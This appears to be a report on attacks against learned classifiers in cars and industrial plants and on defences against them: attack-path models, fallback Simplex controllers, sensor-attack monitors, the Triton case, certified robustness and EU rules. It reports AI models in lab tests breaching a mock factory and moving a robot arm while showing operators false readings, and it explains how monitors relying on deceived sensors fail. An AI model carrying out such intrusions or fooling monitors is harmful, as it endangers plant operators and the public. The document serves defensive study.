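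*Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) combines attack graphs with the ISO/SAE 21434 ratings and counts only the most feasible path to each outcome, so ten equally difficult paths are rated no riskier than one. Under Bitton and colleagues' method, ten independent paths with a likelihood of 0.35 each would give a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. The ISO rule suits a single attacker who picks the easiest path, while Bitton and colleagues' method suits many attackers with different skills and access.

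### An attack as a sequence of choices

In *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, posted in November 2026, Choi, Alfeld and Ma treat an attack as a series of choices that depend on what the car is doing at each moment. The car does not stay in the state an attacker has put it in, because its controller keeps acting, whereas in an attack graph a step that has succeeded stays done.

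Their example is a simplified self-driving car that is always in one of six states: stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing or parking. In each state, certain learned models choose the next action. The attacker knows all the states and how the car moves between them, but has only limited knowledge of the models. In each state, they try to make the car take a chosen action, and succeed with probability $\alpha$, which depends on the state and the action. Otherwise the car does what it would have done anyway. The probability that the car moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ is therefore

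$$P(s\to s')=\alpha\,g+(1-\alpha)\,n.$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the attacker's chosen action leads to $s'$ and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the probability that the car would move to $s'$ without an attack. If an attacker has a 0.5 chance of making a lane-keeping car decelerate, and the car would have decelerated by itself with probability 0.1, the total probability that it decelerates is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

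With these probabilities, standard methods can find the best action in every state for an attacker who wants to reach a target state as soon as possible. That action may depend on models the car is not yet using. For example, an attacker who wants a lane-keeping car to stop can first push it into decelerating or parking, and the better choice depends on how easily they can fool the models the car uses afterward.

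A small example with assumed probabilities shows the effect. The attacker wants to get the car from lane keeping to stopped. Through decelerating, the two steps succeed with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. Through parking, they succeed with 0.2 and 0.9. If the first step fails, the car stays in lane keeping, and if the second fails, it returns there. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two probabilities and $E$ the expected number of steps. Every attempt uses one step, and with probability $p$ it uses another, so

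$$E=1+(1-p)E+p\,[1+(1-q)E],\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E=\frac{1+p}{pq}.$$

| Route | First step | Second step | Both succeed at once | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through decelerating | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% | 7.5 |
| Through parking | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% | 6.7 |

The parking route is faster on average, although its first step is harder, because failed attempts usually end after one step. Failed attempts on the decelerating route often take two. Multiplying the likelihoods, as in an attack graph, would instead favour the decelerating route.

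The best route also depends on how many steps the attacker has time for. With only two steps, the decelerating route is better, with a 20% chance of success. With three steps, the attacker can repeat a failed first step, and the parking route becomes more likely to succeed, at 32.4% versus 30%.

The same calculation can estimate how much a defence would delay an attacker. If engineers reduced the parking route's second probability from 0.9 to 0.7, that route would take 8.6 steps. The attacker would switch to the decelerating route, so the average attack would lengthen only from 6.7 to 7.5 steps.

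What an attacker must fake to stop a car also depends on how the car reacts to obstacles. Choi, Alfeld and Ma point out that a single fake obstacle may stop a car that tends to brake, but one that tends to overtake would drive around it, so the attacker would need to fake an obstruction across several lanes.

The researchers describe the framework as work in progress. They assume the attacker knows every success probability, and they do not measure any on a real car. Each probability is fixed for its state, whereas a real attack may work at noon and fail at dusk. A failed attack has no effect in the model, but in practice it might make the car do something neither the attacker nor the designer intended. The paper contains at least one error, as it states that the attacker favours the route with the smaller chance of success, which contradicts its own formula. The researchers leave redesigning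 the states for better protection to later work.

### The case for ordinary intrusion

Attacks on classifiers may be the wrong thing to worry about. An attacker who can command a valve directly can flood a tank without the harder work of deceiving a model, and can do so even at the many plants that have no classifier. Under the ISO rule for several attack paths, if an attacker can easily send commands to the valve, the flood already has the highest feasibility rating, and a more robust classifier would not lower it.

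Events in 2026 strengthened this argument, because AI made ordinary intrusion easier. On 19 August, the US National Security Agency announced a joint warning with other agencies (NSA, 2026). NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) reports that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens PLCs in the United States and disguising the scripts as monitoring tools. The main targets included manufacturing, energy, water and chemical plants. The attackers searched for PLCs reachable from the internet or poorly protected, and exploited default passwords and known flaws. The agencies wrote that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed for such attacks.

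The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks.

*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on laboratory tests in which AI models attempted such an intrusion. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, ran the tests in a mock factory with hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. The models received the boundaries of the network but no engineering documents. They achieved all eight goals the firm set, and in the last test they took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the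 control zone in just over 16 minutes.

The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer might. One model found a gateway with open connections to 14 industrial devices. It identified a way to send them commands while showing operators false readings, and an attacker who can do that has little need to deceive a classifier.

The tests also had limits. A person had to approve every physical action, one controller at first refused a command to stop, and a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. But over about six months in 2026, according to Pogorelec, conventional attacks outside the laboratory disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days.

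### Why classifiers can still be targets

The easiest route depends on where the attacker starts. A person at the roadside can put up a picture of a sign without breaking into anything, while a car in normal traffic may offer them no network connection to attack. The August warning concerns PLCs that are exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks. Once an operator has disconnected them and changed the default passwords, direct commands become harder to send, which changes how this route compares with others. In the self-driving example, the attacker likewise switched routes once engineers had made the better one harder.

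Ordinary intrusion can also give attackers a reason to deceive a classifier. The agencies advise operators to watch for abnormal activity, which is what anomaly detectors do. The attackers in the warning had already disguised their scripts as monitoring tools to avoid notice. If more plants install learned detectors, an intruder who wants to keep a valve open for 15 minutes may have to deceive one as well. The attack on the classifier would then be a step in the intrusion, so analysts would need to rate the two together.

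AI may also make classifiers easier to attack. Finding a deceptive pattern takes programming, repeated trials and knowledge of published research, and AI models can help with all three. The 2026 evidence shows that intrusion became easier, but it includes no comparison with attacks on classifiers, so it does not show that the gap in difficulty between the two has widened.

The argument that ordinary intrusion is a greater threat than an attack on the classifier is strongest for plants with exposed controllers. These plants should put passwords and network separation before work on the classifier. The argument is much weaker for cars that act on camera images and for well-protected plants that rely on a learned detector to detect intruders.

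### Why nobody can give a frequency

There are too few known attacks on deployed classifiers in physical systems to estimate the risk from past incidents, as an insurer does for house fires using thousands of records. In medicine, for example, Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on a glucose management system when they published their study in 2024.

An absence of known attacks does not show that the rate is low. Suppose 1,000 plants ran learned detectors for a year and recorded no attacks. If attacks were independent and investigators recognised every one, the rate could be as high as about three per 1,000 plants a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 10,000 such plants, that upper limit is about 30 attacks a year. If investigators recognised only one attack in five, it would be about 150.

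Investigators could easily miss such attacks, because they leave much the same evidence as ordinary classifier errors. A car that misreads a sign may be sent for repair. Engineers at Maroochy mistook sabotage for a faulty installation, even though the system involved no learned model.

Even a complete record of past attacks would be a poor guide to future ones. Unlike fires, attacks can become more common because somebody has published a better method, and one new method could make thousands of identical cars vulnerable at the same time. Attackers also respond to defences, to the number of systems worth attacking, and to how difficult or expensive the alternatives are. The number of published attacks cannot replace a record of real ones, because researchers choose targets they can learn from.

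Some parts of the risk are still measurable. If attackers make $\lambda$ attempts a year, the expected yearly loss is

$$\lambda\times p_{\text{label}}\times p_{\text{hazard}}\times L,$$

where $p_{\text{label}}$ is the chance that an attempt produces the wrong label, $p_{\text{hazard}}$ is the chance that this label then leads to an accident, and $L$ is the loss. Experiments can estimate both probabilities, and engineers can estimate the loss. Only the number of attempts is missing.

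Engineers can therefore compare defences without knowing how often attacks happen. A backup switch that halves $p_{\text{hazard}}$ also halves the expected loss, if attackers do not change their behaviour in response. But engineers need to know the attack frequency to work out how much to spend on the switch. If an accident costs $10 million and one attempt in 20 causes an accident without the switch, the switch saves an average of $250,000 per attempt. This saving averages $250,000 a year if there is one attempt a year, but $2,500 a year if there is one attempt a century.

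## Limiting the damage of a wrong label: fallback controls and official rules

Switching to a backup controller lowers the chance that a wrong label causes an accident, though the classifier remains as easy to fool. It can help whatever caused the error, whether a sticker, a backdoor or a flipped bit. Control engineers have long used such backups for software too complex to prove correct. The main alternative is to harden the classifier itself, but hardening so far protects only against changes much smaller than those an attacker can make to a real scene.

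### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha set out the idea behind the Simplex architecture in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The architecture switches between two controllers, one built for performance and one for reliability (Crenshaw, 2008). In current versions, the performance controller may be a neural network, and the reliability controller is a fallback simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor decides which controller commands the actuators. Engineers must verify the monitor too, but they don't have to prove anything about the neural network.

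Sha (2008) compares using a fallback controller to sorting a list in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A computer can run a fast but unproven sorting program, check whether the result is in order, and use a slow, proven program if it is not. In a control loop, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct, but the monitor can still safely accept the command if the fallback controller could recover from the resulting state. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The newer software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

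*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states $R$ as those from which the fallback controller can keep the process safe from then on. Let $S$ be all the safe states, and let $F(x_t,\Delta)$ be every state that the process could reach from its present state $x_t$ before the next check, $\Delta$ later. The learned controller may stay in charge only while

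$$F(x_t,\Delta)\subseteq R\subseteq S.$$

Al-Eryani (2026) warns in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that designers often confuse $R$ with $S$. A car travelling at 50 km/h five metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but no fallback controller can prevent the crash.

### Switching in time

In the imaginary water tank, the level rises by 1.6 m an hour and the tank overflows at 1.2 m. Suppose a monitor reads a separate level gauge every 30 seconds, and the inlet valve takes 60 seconds to close. With level $h$, net inflow $Q$, base area $A$ and closing time $t_c$, the learned controller may stay in charge while

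$$h+\frac{Q}{A}\,(\Delta+t_c)\le h_{\max}.$$

The water can rise by 4 cm in those 90 seconds, so the fallback controller must take over at 1.16 m. If an attacker makes the classifier output "normal" from 0.8 m onwards, the fallback controller starts to close the inlet after about 13.5 minutes and the tank does not overflow. Engineers have to use the largest possible net inflow in this calculation. If a failed outlet pump could double the net inflow, the fallback controller must take over at 1.12 m.

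*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a fallback for when driving software fails to detect an obstacle. Baidu's Apollo software drives the car, while a separate program uses geometry instead of a learned model to find obstacles in the lidar measurements. This program does not classify what it finds, since a car can avoid an object without knowing what it is. If it finds an obstacle in the car's path that Apollo has missed, the car brakes.

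This works only if the car can stop within the distance $D$ at which the program is certain to detect the obstacle, less a safety margin. With deceleration $a$ and computing delay $L$, the car needs $vL+v^2/2a$ to stop from speed $v$, so the highest safe speed is

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{(aL)^2+2aD}-aL.$$

For the simulated car, the limit was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), corresponding to a $D$ of about 21 m. The researchers removed a stationary vehicle from Apollo's detections and varied the car's starting speed and distance. The car avoided every collision that full braking from the start would have avoided when it was below the limit, but crashed more often than under full braking when it was above it.

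The calculation used a delay of 10 milliseconds, although the worst measured times for the safety program add up to 48 milliseconds. The longer delay would lower the limit only slightly, to about 17.4 m/s. Weaker brakes would lower it much more, to about 13 m/s (47 km/h) at a deceleration of 4 m/s² instead of 7.5.

Bansal and colleagues also ran the geometric program on recordings of real traffic in clear weather and reported that it missed none of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. They first inspected 163 apparent misses by hand, and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels in the dataset and ten to a vehicle that the program had split in two.

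The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away. The safety program would not stop a car at a sign hidden by stickers, because nothing blocks the road. It also does not intervene if Apollo detects an object but gives it the wrong label.

Engineers must also choose how to calculate the switching condition. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that formulas derived in advance need little computing power but can be too cautious, so the fallback controller takes over unnecessarily. Checking each command while the system runs avoids some of this caution but takes more computing power. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used such checks to do without a verified fallback controller. In their simulations, neural networks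 sometimes gave unsafe commands to groups of F-16 aircraft, but the checks prevented collisions.

### When the monitor relies on the deceived sensor

If the tank's monitor used the same camera as the classifier, a doctored picture would cause errors in both, and the fallback controller would never take over. The insulin dose limit in GlucOS has the same weakness. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on AI agents in power grids, points out that the Simplex design assumes the monitor has access to the true state of the process.

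Al-Eryani worked out how many measurements a monitor needs when an attacker can falsify some of them. If the attacker controls any $q$ measurements, those left after removing any $2q$ must still be enough to tell whether the process is safe. A tank whose gauges all measure the level therefore needs at least $2q+1$ gauges. If there are two gauges and they read 0.9 m and 1.3 m, the monitor cannot tell which is false. A third gauge settles the matter if the attacker controls only one. If the attacker controls two, the tank needs five gauges for the true readings to outnumber the false ones.

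One gauge that the attacker can't reach can do the same job, no matter how many others are false. Al-Eryani simulated a mobile phone network, in which some measurements come from handsets and others from counters inside the base stations. With three trusted counters, the monitor could tolerate six false measurements instead of two. The proofs assume a linear process and noiseless measurements, so the exact numbers may not hold for a plant.

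When a monitor cannot determine the true state, it can act as if the worst state consistent with its readings were true. In one simulated attack, a monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred answer never switched to the fallback control, and the load reached 53 times its limit. A monitor that assumed the worst switched in time and kept the load below 60% of the limit. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach, allowing only actions that are safe for every possible state.

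An attacker can exploit this caution. When the gauges read 0.9 m and 1.3 m, the monitor closes the inlet, so falsifying one gauge no longer causes a flood but can leave a town without water. Al-Eryani shows that no monitor limited to the same measurements can avoid this.

Separate software is a weaker safeguard than a separate sensor. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* cites experiments in which independently written versions of a program failed together more often than expected by chance. Two teams that train detectors on the same public images may well produce models with the same weaknesses, and an image altered to fool one network often fools another.

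### When no safe state is close

A fallback controller also needs a safe state that it can reach in time. Closing the inlet makes a water tank safe, but switching off the pump does not make a sewage system safe, because sewage keeps arriving. A car that stops in its lane on a motorway may be hit from behind. Stopping an insulin pump does not undo the doses it has already given.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic system that prevents collisions with the ground by rolling the aircraft and pulling up. The system has to act while the aircraft is still high enough to complete the manoeuvre. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing fallback controller designs for setting no deadline for returning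 the process to safety. A guarantee that the process will eventually recover is of little use if operators need it to recover within ten seconds.

Returning control to the learned model can be risky too. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) recommends waiting until the process has settled, because rapid switching between two stable controllers can itself make a system unstable. After an attack, waiting for the process to settle is not enough, since the altered sign or false gauge may still be there. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues retrain the neural network after it gives an unsafe command, then return control to it. They tested this on a simulated rover and an artificial pancreas, among other systems. If the system is under attack, this retraining could add the attacker's false readings to the training data.

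### Safety trips and the Triton attack

Many industrial plants have an older form of fallback, a safety trip that shuts the process down when a measurement passes a fixed limit. The float switch in the tank is a simple example. Large plants use a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, controllers and valves, separate from the equipment that runs the process. An attacker who prevents a classifier from raising an alarm still has to defeat the trip.

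In 2017 attackers tried to disable such a system. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they entered the office network of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, moved into the control network, and reached the safety controllers. They installed the Triton malware, which changed the controllers' software in memory and gave the attackers complete remote control of them. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute.

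The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, also from 2022, reports an indictment of one of the institute's programmers. It alleges that the attackers designed Triton to let the plant run in an unsafe state while appearing normal, but that the malware instead caused a fault and the safety system shut the plant down twice. No court has tested these allegations, but the FBI also attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware. The shutdown led investigators to discover the intrusion.

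The Triton attack shows what can go wrong with a fallback controller, although no classifier was involved. Sha's design requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, but at this plant a network path led to the simple part. The controllers did fail safely by shutting the process down when they detected an anomaly, but a version of Triton without the bugs might not have triggered the shutdown.

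A shared path like this can outweigh everything else in a reliability calculation. Suppose an attacker fools a classifier in half of all attempts, and the trip fails by chance one time in 1,000. The classifier and the trip then both fail in one attempt in 2,000. If 5% of attackers can also disable the trip, both fail in about one attempt in 40, and a more reliable trip would hardly change that figure.

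The FBI recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks and using one-way connections where other programs need their data. Many safety controllers have a physical key that must be in the "program" position before anyone can change their software. The FBI advises plants to audit these keys and to show operators an alarm whenever one is in that position. A mechanical float switch or relief valve doesn't need these protections, because nobody can reprogram it.

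### Hardening the model

Adversarial training tries to prevent the wrong label in the first place. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of it in 2014. Engineers choose the network's weights $\theta$ to keep its error $J$ low even after the worst change $\delta$ of limited size:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Finding the worst change exactly is too hard, so the training program runs an attack and uses the worst change it finds. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that this underestimates the true worst case. A network may therefore resist the attack used in training but fail against a stronger one.

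Certified training calculates an upper limit on the error instead. It tracks the lowest and highest values each neuron could take and trains the network to keep the correct label ahead even in the worst combination of those values. The resulting network is easier to prove robust but often less accurate on ordinary images. The best recent methods, including the one by Melis and colleagues, combine the two kinds of training.

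The hypothetical stop-sign classifier with 10,000 weights of 0.1 or −0.1 shows what a certificate guarantees. The classifier gives the photograph a score of 5, and changing every pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can lower that score by at most $1{,}000\,\epsilon$. The label therefore cannot change if each pixel changes by less than 0.005, which is a little over one of 255 brightness steps.

Researchers often measure the total change instead, as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, explain that if the score can change by at most $K$ for each unit of total change, the label is safe within a radius of

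$$r=\frac{|f(x)|}{K}.$$

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose labels are guaranteed within a chosen radius. For the stop-sign classifier, $K$ is 10 and the radius is 0.5.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports some of the highest figures. Its method, HyCAS, adds random noise to the image, and the guarantees of such methods are statistical, not absolute.

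| Test images | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten categories) | 0.75 | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 12.5% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 categories) | 1.5 | 32.7% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 24.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 0.5 | 61.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 1.0 | 41.4% |

On unaltered images, HyCAS was 85.4% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 72.3% on ImageNet. LipNeXt gives absolute guarantees, an approach that used to work poorly for large networks. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt networks with one to two billion weights and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type.

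These radii are tiny compared with the change a sticker makes. An ImageNet picture usually has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. A total change of 1.5, spread evenly, shifts each value by about one brightness step. A sticker that covers 2% of the picture and changes each value there by half its range makes a total change of about 27, more than 18 times as much. Even at a radius of 1.5, a correct label was guaranteed for only a third of the images.

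A certificate also does not cover a sign photographed from another angle or in different light, unless the pixels change little enough. It does not help when someone tapes a doctored picture in front of the camera, since the classifier may label that picture correctly. It applies only to the weights the engineers tested, so it no longer holds if a bit flips or someone replaces the model file. The usual measure of the size of a change is also poorly suited to plants, because an attacker who controls four readings out of 82 can change each of them by a large amount.

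A fallback controller with its own sensor can limit the harm in all these cases, so it should usually come before hardening the classifier. Hardening is more useful where no fallback exists, as in cars that read road signs with a single camera. It can also keep a plant running, because an attacker who has more trouble fooling the model has fewer chances to force the process into its fallback.

### Guidance for plants

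In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its eight partner agencies recommended that every process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. They advised operators to set thresholds for reverting, such as a minimum level of model performance. Operators should also plan how to bypass or replace the model, and include this in their safety procedures and their plans for responding to attacks.

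The agencies advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop. They warn that when a model influences control directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or points at which a person has to intervene. Human intervention suits slow processes such as the filling tank, but fast ones such as braking need an automatic fallback.

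The agencies are firmer about language models. These models can produce plausible but false information, so the agencies write that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The agencies do not rule out the small classifiers that some PLCs already run, but they caution that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own. The guidance is voluntary and does not explain how to calculate a switching condition.

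Manual control may be the weakest part of this advice. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The article's figure comes from *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report in which the OT Cyber Coalition asks the US government to make resilience a central aim of its AI security policy.

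Some organisations in the survey's 85% may be able to run part of their operations by hand, or all of them for a day, so the figure is not a failure rate for manual fallback. Closing a valve to prevent a flood takes only minutes. But finding out how an attacker changed a model, and then retraining and testing it, could easily take longer than two days. The crews who worked Maroochy's pumps by hand could not keep up for even two days.

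CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment without it, so a manual fallback that works when a plant installs a model may not work five years later. A plant that keeps its old conventional control program installed, tested and ready to take over depends much less on having enough trained people on site. Manual control can then be the last resort, and regular drills would show how long the staff can run the plant by hand.

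US guidance from April 2026 applies "zero trust" to operational technology. A zero-trust network checks every request for access, even from users and devices already inside it. This would make it harder for an intruder to move from an office computer to a safety controller, as the Triton attackers did, or to rewrite a model file. It does not protect against an attacker who alters what a sensor observes, because a genuine camera with valid credentials will still transmit an image of a doctored sign. Al-Eryani makes the same point about handsets that accurately report conditions an attacker has created.

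Old equipment limits how far plants can follow such advice. The IT Nerd quotes John Strand, the owner of a security company, who calls the coalition's recommendations excellent but 15 to 20 years late. He argues that operators cannot easily replace many old systems and cannot even isolate some of them without disrupting essential services.

### Binding rules in Europe and for vehicles

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Their makers must take suitable measures against poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause errors. Robustness may also be achieved through backup and fail-safe plans, so a maker need not rely on hardening alone. The article sets no minimum certified accuracy or radius.

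High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include AI safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introductory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A classifier that shuts a valve to prevent a flood could therefore be subject to Article 15's requirements for high-risk systems, while one that only detects cyber intrusions probably would not.

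As passed, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists, such as water supply, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. On either timetable, the duties for AI in those products do not yet apply in December 2026.

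The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard, where the circumstances and risks call for it. An independent body must assess the compliance of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. That assessment may come too early to catch an attacker poisoning the model during later retraining at the plant.

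Cars come mainly under vehicle-approval law, and most of the AI Act's duties do not apply to them directly. UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and monitor and respond to attacks. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, but the United States does not apply it. The regulation does not prescribe a test with altered road signs, so a carmaker could comply with a careful assessment that rates sticker attacks as unlikely, without measuring whether its cars stop at altered stop signs.
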